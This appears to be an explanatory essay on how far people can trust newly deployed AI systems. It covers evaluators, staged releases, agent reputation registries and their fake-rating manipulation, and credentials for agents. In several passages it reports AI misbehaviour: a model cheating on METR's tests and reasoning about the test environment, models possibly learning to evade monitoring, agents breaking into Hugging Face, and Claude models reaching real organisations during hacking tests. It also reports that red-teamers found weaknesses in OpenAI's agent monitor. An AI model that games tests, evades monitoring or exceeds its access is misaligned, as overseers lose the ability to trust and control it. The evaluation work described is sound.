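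METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The lowest figure is probably the most relevant to Paul, because he wants the system to do its work within the rules. But he should also pay attention to the cheating itself, because a single estimate of task length can't describe both competence and willingness to follow the rules. METR says it mainly tested what the model could do, not whether it would behave as its developer intended.

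METR nevertheless took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed the incidents through its own monitoring and reported them, so it would probably notice worse ones too. METR adds that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A model that new training has made honest and one that it has only made better at hiding might both pass the test. If so, a pass would not help testers tell them apart, just as Jia Tan's good contributions did not help Lasse Collin tell an honest contributor from a malicious one. Models can behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol was reasoning about the test environment. METR thinks testers would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring.

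Even a genuine pass on a test may not tell Paul much about how well the system would do his own work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, criticizes tests like METR's for using well-defined, self-contained tasks with results that are easy to check. In real workplaces, people often have to find out what needs doing, and they may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Paul's tenants write vague messages about damp, and he may not know for a year whether the repair was the right one.

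Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some evidence of how large the difference is. It compares forecasts that extend test results into the future with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam finds that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. The length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in its own work at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast. The companies chose what to measure and publish, and Naam is mainly attacking the forecasts. Still, the evidence comes from people who relied on the models, so it deserves considerable weight where it conflicts with the tests.

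### Staged release

A developer can also let a few customers use a model before everyone else. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paying ChatGPT users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

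The first stage was very short. Hall (2026) reported a day later, in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, that the model was already reaching Business and Pro customers.

A day may be long enough to discover some faults. If a model fails once in 10,000 tasks and the failure is immediately obvious, a stage of 30,000 tasks has a 95% chance of revealing it, whether that takes a day or a month. A stage of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it. But a day is too short for a fault that people notice only later, such as a false invoice that an accountant finds at the end of the year.

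The phased rollout also had a purpose besides finding faults. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach what the company calls the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. This can protect people from what others might do with the model even if nobody learns anything new about how reliable it is. The limit on cybersecurity abilities seems closer to Paul's small first job, because it reduces what most users could do with the model and doesn't depend on a stage lasting only a few days.

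OpenAI announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), this model also reached the critical level in cybersecurity and was the company's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. The model was already available to paying subscribers and software developers, and InfoCity mentions no smaller initial release. If there was none, OpenAI was presumably trusting the new version in part because of its roughly two months' experience with GPT-6 Astra.

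Paul can set up his own stages, whatever the developer does. OpenAI lets organisations restrict Astra to approved websites and applications and require approval before consequential actions. It suggests starting with a limited configuration and expanding it. Paul could let the system read messages for a month, then book repairs, then pay invoices under £100. Each step gives him a record at little risk. But a thousand polite replies are little evidence of how the system will handle payments, so he should expect to start almost afresh each time he grants a new kind of permission.

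### ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents

Paul at least knows which company made his system. On open online markets, AI agents buy services from other agents without a person checking each seller, and anyone can offer a service under a new name. ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries that would let an agent look up an unfamiliar seller's reputation before paying. The registries are stored on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls them.

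The standard has three parts. An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. A reputation registry stores ratings from other accounts. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put one into use on the main networks by the time of the first large study. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in late January and early February 2026 to 13 May.

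| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with ratings | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of those accounts that look like coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
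| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the suspected fakes | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents had little more than a name. Xiong and colleagues say in their summary that 3% to 15% had "live" services, but their detailed count is of services listed in an agent's file, so the share with working services may have been lower.

Few ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The only rule against self-praise stops an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but an owner can get round this by opening another account.

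The registry's simple average is also very easy to move. Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and the highest possible rating is 100. The number of perfect ratings it needs to raise its average to a target *t* is

n × (t − m) / (100 − t).

An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. On Base, they would cost about one cent. The median agent needed only one. The registry doesn't limit ratings to 100, so a single extreme rating can shift an average just as much. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

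The evidence of coordination is less direct. Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewing account got its first money and grouped accounts that shared a source. Some of these accounts may be genuine, since honest people can also share a source, for instance by buying their first coins from the same exchange. But the largest groups also gave long lists of agents the same few scores and labels, which looks automated. On Base, one account rated the same agent 1,181 times.

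Among agents that also had other ratings, the suspected fake ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result.

ERC-8004's designers never meant the raw average rating to be a measure of trust. They warned that fake accounts could distort it and expected other services to filter the ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that the systems for rating reviewers that this filtering would require did not yet exist. Agents' identities are also transferable, so someone can buy an identity with a good reputation and run a different agent under it.

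### How Anduin and AgentValve treat newcomers

Since anyone can write a rating for less than a cent, several researchers have proposed using payments as evidence instead. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that needs no ratings from users. Suppose Paul's agent has paid a translation service $4, and another landlord's agent has paid the same service $8 and a mapping service $8. Anduin treats each payment as a pipe whose width is the amount paid, and calculates how much could flow from Paul to the mapping service. In the simplest version, the mapping service's rating from Paul's point of view is 4, the width of the narrowest pipe.

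It costs a fraudster almost nothing to have his fake customers pay his fake service, because he gets the money back. But to connect them to Paul, he has to pay the translation service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that his rating can't exceed what he spends this way, however many accounts he opens.

The test of Anduin used 66 million payments worth $6.1 million, most of them tiny. For 813 buyers who later tried a new provider, the best version of Anduin put the provider they chose at the top of the list about 23% of the time. Counting shared customers did equally well. But an attacker would have to spend $8,259 to top all 813 lists under Anduin, compared with $358 under the simple count. Reaching the top 25 on every list would cost only $554.

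Payment is an imperfect sign of satisfaction, though. In about half of the buyer-provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once, and some of those buyers may have been disappointed. The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the fraudster's service, so it doesn't cover a provider that does good work for a year and then starts to cheat.

Anduin does almost nothing for newcomers. A buyer who has made no payments sees no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting from a vetted list. One payment is enough to produce some ratings. A new provider has no rating until someone who shares a provider with the buyer pays it. Beginners on oDesk had the same problem, because they needed an employer to take the first risk. The new provider could perhaps get a rating by making payments as the fraudster does, since Anduin can't distinguish between their payments.

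*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) lets newcomers buy a small amount of trust openly. It sets a dollar limit on how much each participant trusts another, and allows a payment only if there is enough unused trust along a path from buyer to seller. If honest participants together extend $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts, they risk at most $20 with him, even if he opens 10,000 more accounts.

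A new provider pays a nonrefundable fee and receives an equal amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", a trust anchor that the system assumes to be honest. A provider that pays $5 can accept purchases of up to $5 at a time. The root doesn't assess the provider, but it has a limited budget for such grants. If the provider takes a buyer's $5 and delivers nothing, the buyer can report it. The provider then loses the $5 of trust and has gained no more than the fee it paid.

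Even if no one trusts a new buyer, it can make a first payment as long as the root has enough unused trust in the chosen provider. If the buyer is satisfied, it then trusts that provider directly for the amount it paid.

This is an entry fee, as in Friedman and Resnick's model, but it also limits the size of the first job. That limit can rise quickly. When a buyer is happy with a $5 purchase, the root's $5 becomes available again and the buyer adds $5 of its own, so buyers can have $10 at risk with the provider. If they use all $10 and are satisfied, the limit rises to $20. A swindler who can do honest work cheaply therefore has a good reason to wait. Zhang and colleagues promise only that losses can't exceed the trust that honest participants have extended. Buyers who worry about patient swindlers can choose to risk less.

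The system also relies on buyers to complain. If a cheated buyer stays silent until the deadline, AgentValve treats the purchase as neutral and the provider keeps its trust. Zhang and colleagues estimate that approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. AgentValve may therefore suit larger purchases better than the tiny ones that agents mostly make now. So far Zhang and colleagues have tested it only as a prototype, partly with artificial data.

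Anduin and AgentValve both attach the record to an account, not to a particular model. An owner can therefore replace the model behind an account and keep the old model's record. Buyers would then trust the new model because of the old one's work, and neither system would notify them of the change.

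## Who can vouch for a newly deployed AI system

Paul's AI system has been on sale for a week, so hardly anyone has relied on it to pay invoices. Several organisations may have examined it before its release, and others may do so later. But they see different things, and few of them check whether the system will pay the right people the right amounts, which is what Paul wants to know.

| Voucher | What it sees | Who pays | What it loses by being wrong | What it attests |
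|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything it thinks to look for | The developer | Customers, and sometimes lawsuits | That it ran certain tests and got certain results |
| Outside evaluators | What the developer agrees to show them | Donors or the developer | Their reputation | Answers to questions agreed with the developer |
| Government institutes | Versions that developers share voluntarily | Taxpayers | Public standing | Mainly how far a model could help with serious harm, such as cyberattacks |
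| Auditors required by law | What the law lets them demand | Often the developer | Possibly the right to audit | That the developer meets its legal duties |
| Makers of public benchmarks | The model's answers | Universities, companies or donors | The benchmark's standing | The share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completes |

### The developer's own account

Developers usually publish a *system card* with a new model, which reports the tests they ran, the faults they found and the safeguards they added. The developer can see more of the model than anyone else, but it is vouching for its own work, and it chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Readers can put more weight on the faults a system card mentions than on its reassurances, because a developer gains little by inventing faults.

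A developer whose models cause harm can lose customers and may be sued. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state's claims are allegations, but the threat of such a suit gives developers a reason to look for faults before release.

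System cards also report some tests by outsiders. METR, the nonprofit that had trouble scoring GPT-5.6 Sol, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on unpublished machine-learning research. According to an online summary titled *METR*, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but it judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Someone who wanted a research assistant could learn a little from this test, but Paul could learn almost nothing from it about how well the model would handle invoices.

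### Evaluators whom the developer lets in

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names METR, two other private evaluators and the American and British government institutes, and says that outside testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final candidates. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered long autonomous tasks, deception, evasion of oversight, the planning of laboratory work and hacking. These tests are sensible if the worry is a disaster, but a landlord who reads that independent experts have tested a model may take this as a general sign of quality, much as web users misread the browser padlock.

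Outside reviewers have often had to rely largely on what the developer gave them. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the evidence it used included five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. That is far more than Paul will ever see, but most of it came from Anthropic.

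In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI developers' offices, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic was the first to do so. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by mid-October six METR employees had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom so far. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

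On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ a good deal.

| Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on its work or on what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models try to subvert the systems that control them | It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
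| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce (six weeks) | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

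According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and an unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

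Critics think OpenAI has retreated from Altman's pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that these are short pilots, that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of the terms the article criticises appear in the evaluators' own announcements. The critics seem right that the pilots fall short of the pledge, but the pilots could still be useful, since an evaluator who can examine one training run closely may find something that OpenAI missed.

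OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it too. The accord is voluntary, so a developer that gives its assessors too little access risks embarrassment but not a fine.

### Why the right to publish matters

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of good systems and 20% of bad ones. One favourable report then raises the probability that a system is good from 50% to 82%. But if the developer has three such evaluators judge the system independently and publishes one favourable report if it gets any, a bad system will get at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, and a good system almost always will. If Paul knows only that some evaluator passed the system, the odds that it is good rise by a factor of about 2 instead of 4.5,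 which brings the probability to only 67%, even if the evaluator who wrote the report was honest.

METR's right to publish on its work with Anthropic and Transluce's right to say what OpenAI refused to show it both guard against this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Redactions still do some harm, because readers who can't see the evidence have to rely more on the evaluator's judgement, but they can at least give the conclusion less weight if they know that something is missing.

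Unlike Gujarat's auditors, some of these evaluators take no fee from the companies they examine. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models, according to its *Featured Research*. It is funded by other sources, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, so they can't own its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

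The developer still chooses its evaluators, and they need access to do their work, so an evaluator that writes a harsh report might not be invited back. This pressure is probably weaker than that on an auditor who needs the fee to pay his staff, and a developer that expelled METR after a critical report would attract attention. But nobody assigns evaluators to AI developers at random, as the Gujarat researchers did with auditors.

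Access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers, as DigiNotar was. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. In the other, attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

### Governments and the law

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart don't depend on developers for money, but they do depend on them for access to unreleased models, which developers share voluntarily. A government institute also has its own reasons to be cautious or lenient, since ministers may want both safe models and developers' investment. Its tests mostly concern threats to the public, so Paul would learn more from them about whether criminals could misuse the model than about whether it would pay an invoice twice.

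If METR and a government institute both approve of a model, Paul shouldn't assume the two opinions are independent. METR is a partner of the British institute, belongs to a consortium run by the American one, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. METR and the institutes may therefore share blind spots, which is hard to avoid in a field with so few experts.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. It can act without a developer's invitation. It can demand documents, require access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a favourable finding would show only that the developer had met its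 duties under the Act.

Legislation in Illinois and California addresses AI audits and oversight of the auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. California's SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety. It would also have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

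The two Californian ideas work better together than alone. If developers can choose among private certifiers and a certificate gives them legal protection, certifiers have a reason to compete by being lenient, as TRUSTe seems to have been with its privacy seals. A register that records complaints would make lenient certifiers easier to spot, as long as someone can tell when a certificate was wrong.

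An annual audit also suits a company better than a model. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's successor after about two months, so by the time of a yearly audit, customers would already rely on some models and might have stopped using others. The auditor could establish whether the developer follows its testing procedures. That would give Paul a reason to believe the next system card, but he would also have to trust the auditor.

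### SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of scoring. Anyone can run the tasks and compare the scores, so a benchmark seems to avoid the problem of interested vouchers. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects. For each problem, the model writes a change to the software, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI paid programmers to screen the problems before publishing the set in 2024, so the word "Verified" is OpenAI's endorsement of the problems.

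In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set. If those tests reject every solution except the one their writers had in mind, a programmer who solved all 500 problems correctly in her own way would score about 84%. A model could score higher if it had been trained on the expected solutions, and OpenAI found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect memorized solutions rather than better programming.

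OpenAI was judging a test on which its own models compete, and a developer benefits if its models' failures can be blamed on flaws in the test. But the finding about training cast doubt on high scores, including OpenAI's own. The audit also provides little evidence about the problems that models usually solved, whose tests are probably sounder. A bigger worry for someone deciding whether to trust a system is that problems that professionals had screened served as a standard measure for about a year and a half before this audit. Checking an answer to a programming problem is also much easier than checking whether a letter to a tenant was tactful.

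### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking abilities. Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their usual safeguards so that testers could measure what they could do. Testers try to keep a model away from real systems, but according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, a configuration mistake in a third party's test environment let the models reach systems outside it.

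The organisations that were harmed had not agreed to take part in a test. Testers usually make sure that a test can't harm outsiders, and these testers believed they had. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and resumed them with new controls, which it described at the end of August.

This was an ordinary mistake that careful people can learn to prevent, so it doesn't show that outside testing is hopeless. But such mistakes matter more as models become more capable. A weaker model might never have found the way out, and the testers could have gone on thinking that their environment was closed. Testers may therefore overestimate how well a clean record with weak models shows that they can test strong ones safely.

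### Can an outside audit justify early trust?

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. If the comparison holds, people can reasonably trust a new model on the word of outsiders who have looked inside the company, as depositors trust a bank without seeing its books.

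Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank examiners works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners and that their processes have been examined for decades. He thinks six people can't audit a leading AI developer, because the documents alone will take most of their time. Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

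The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports part of Krell's objection. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often wrong or overconfident. He also said there is a lack of good methods for understanding what many AI agents working together are doing and aiming at.

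An AI reader that makes mistakes can still be worth using because it can read far more transcripts than people can. Suppose a developer has a million transcripts of its model's work, and 20 of them contain serious misconduct. Six people who each read 50 a day for 80 working days get through 24,000. If they pick transcripts at random, they have only a 38% chance of reading at least one of the 20. An AI reader could go through all million. If it has an independent 50% chance of recognising each case of misconduct, it will almost certainly catch at least one. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the transcripts, the six people would have about 10,000 to check, well under the 24,000 they have time to read.

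But the AI reader's mistakes may not be independent. If there is a 30% chance that it can't recognise this kind of misconduct at all, there is a 30% chance that it will miss all 20 instances. To estimate that 30%, the evaluators would need experience with AI readers, which are also a new kind of trustee. Anyone who relies on the report is then also relying on an AI system much like the one being examined.

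The evaluators' record is also short. METR lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of which involved the developer. Even if all 15 verdicts had proved right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate would be about 18%. But few of the verdicts have had a proper test. When an evaluator concludes that a model is unlikely to cause a disaster and none follows, the verdict may have been right, or the risk may have been real but the disaster didn't happen.

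Still, inexperienced evaluators can be useful if they look for things they would recognise. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had also found several in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic that March. These evaluators clearly did not pass everything they tested. The OpenAI result also weakens METR's earlier hope that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

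How much an audit can justify depends largely on the claim. Apollo Research will assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training gave them no incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that anyone monitoring a model's reasoning could detect it. The claim about internal use concerns the past, so a competent investigator with full records and enough time can check it. The claim about detection is much harder to check, because it covers attempts no one has seen and methods of concealment that perhaps no one has thought of. An evaluator who vouches for it could be wrong even after careful testing, as the engineers who tested the Comet's cabin were.

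Krell's objection is therefore strongest when evaluators predict how a model will behave in conditions nobody has observed, and much weaker when they report what a developer did or that a particular safeguard failed under attack. Early trust can reasonably rest on such reports if it stays within what they cover. A good outside audit makes it less likely that the developer of Paul's system is hiding something serious, so Paul might let the system read his tenants' messages. But the audit does little to help him decide whether to let the system pay £10,000 without asking.

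### Credentials for agents that meet across organisations

An endorsement that covered invoices would be more useful to Paul, and to other people's agents. Suppose Paul's agent asks a repair firm's agent for a quote, and the firm's agent hires a third agent to order the parts. Paul's agent has no history with either of them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that agents carry signed credentials, each for a particular kind of work, instead of a single score. An agent that needed a legal document translated would look for another agent with a credential in legal translation from a reputable issuer.

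If a reputation is just a count of completed jobs, an agent can build one by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs, a trick that Tomašev and colleagues expect. Task-specific credentials help because a credential in legal translation, for example, at least shows that someone has vouched for the harder skill. The signature proves who issued the credential and that nobody has altered it, but not that the issuer was right.

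For the third agent, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that each agent answer for the one it hires:

1. The repair firm's agent monitors the agent that orders the parts.
2. It writes a short report on how well the work went and signs it.
3. It sends the report to Paul's agent along with its own.
4. Paul's agent judges whether the repair firm's agent is good at monitoring, perhaps because a trusted third party has certified its methods.

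Paul's agent then only has to assess its immediate partner, and the firm needn't reveal its suppliers. As with Paul's sister and her surveyor, the weak point is how well each party judges others. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent that can do a task but can't judge other agents should ask an outside verifier before passing work on.

They also warn against relying on credentials alone when the stakes are high, because a criminal may trick an agent into misusing a valid credential. For sensitive work, they would grant an agent permission only for the current task, sometimes with a person's approval. An agent that hired another would pass on only the permissions needed for that part of the job. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, they would cancel its permission throughout the chain. These measures would limit what Paul could lose even if the credential turned out to be worthless.

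The Google DeepMind paper proposes a design and reports no trial of the whole system. A credential would also have to specify the model's version and tools, or an owner could swap the model unnoticed, as in Anduin and AgentValve.

The larger obstacle is that somebody has to issue these credentials. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can set the rules and check each agent itself. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, the platform can presumably act as the trust anchor. On the open internet, no authority governs everyone, and there is not yet any trusted public infrastructure for issuing and verifying claims about agents. ERC-8004 provides public registries but doesn't settle whose entries to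 trust.

Paul could therefore use such credentials sooner on a platform for landlords and tradespeople than on the open internet. The platform's owner could test billing agents on sample jobs and remove those that overcharged, and it could lose customers if it did this badly. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill. If the web's certificate authorities are a guide, someone will also have to oversee the issuers of credentials.

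### Does trust in institutions carry over to AI?

Many people will decide whether to trust an AI system without reading any audit. Those who already trust their government or its regulators may also trust the systems these bodies seem to endorse. Levy thinks people come to trust experts in the same way.

In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) analysed survey answers from 405 people in China who had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. They compared trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with trust in ChatGPT, and measured rational trust (in a system's competence and reliability) separately from emotional trust (in its goodwill). People with more trust in institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek and viewed its competence more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage over ChatGPT was smaller among people with less trust in institutions.

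The survey can't show that trust in institutions caused the difference. National pride, for instance, could make someone think well of both the government and DeepSeek. The participants were also mostly young, many of them students, and had used a foreign system despite Chinese restrictions, so they are not typical.

The connection looks less regular across countries. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) used provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 respondents in 24 national samples. The best predictor of thinking AI is good for humanity was general optimism about science and technology, which was among the leading predictors in every sample. Trust mattered too, but its role varied with the country and with whom people trusted.

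Flanders and Nungsari describe two ways trust in institutions might affect opinion of AI. People who trust their institutions may expect them to govern AI well, while people who distrust them may welcome AI as a replacement for officials they think corrupt or biased. These effects would work against each other, which could help explain the uneven results, but the survey can't separate them because it didn't ask whether people wanted AI to replace anyone. It also asked only about AI in general, and a person can think AI is good for humanity but still refuse to give it access to her bank account.

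Labels on particular systems have had mixed effects as well. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, labels that rated AI models for accuracy and energy use, much like the labels on washing machines. The credibility of the label's issuer was one of the main influences on their trust, but they disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves or leave it to a third party. One called the label "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". Fischer and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, one of which found that trust labels made people trust AI systems more, while the other found no evidence of this. The results may differ because labels matter most for systems that seem moderately trustworthy, and change few minds about those that seem very good or very bad.

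None of these studies measured whether the systems deserved people's trust. When a user trusts a chatbot because she trusts her government, she has evidence about the chatbot only if the government has examined it, or at least made its developer answerable, for the kind of thing she wants it to do.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) object to the idea of producing trust through standards and audits. Drawing on Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships, they argue that trust in AI has to grow from long-term work with the communities a system affects. People who have suffered discrimination or surveillance may reasonably distrust a system that meets every formal standard. The paper gives examples from healthcare and education.

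The objection underestimates audits. A good test can reveal whether a system pays false invoices, whatever anyone's relationship with the developer. But the objection is right that most vouching leaves some people out. Paul's tenants didn't choose the system that will read their messages about damp, and an auditor's report to Paul gives them little reason to trust it. If Paul let them help decide which messages it may answer, and made it easy to reach him when the system made a mistake, they could begin to judge it from their own experience.
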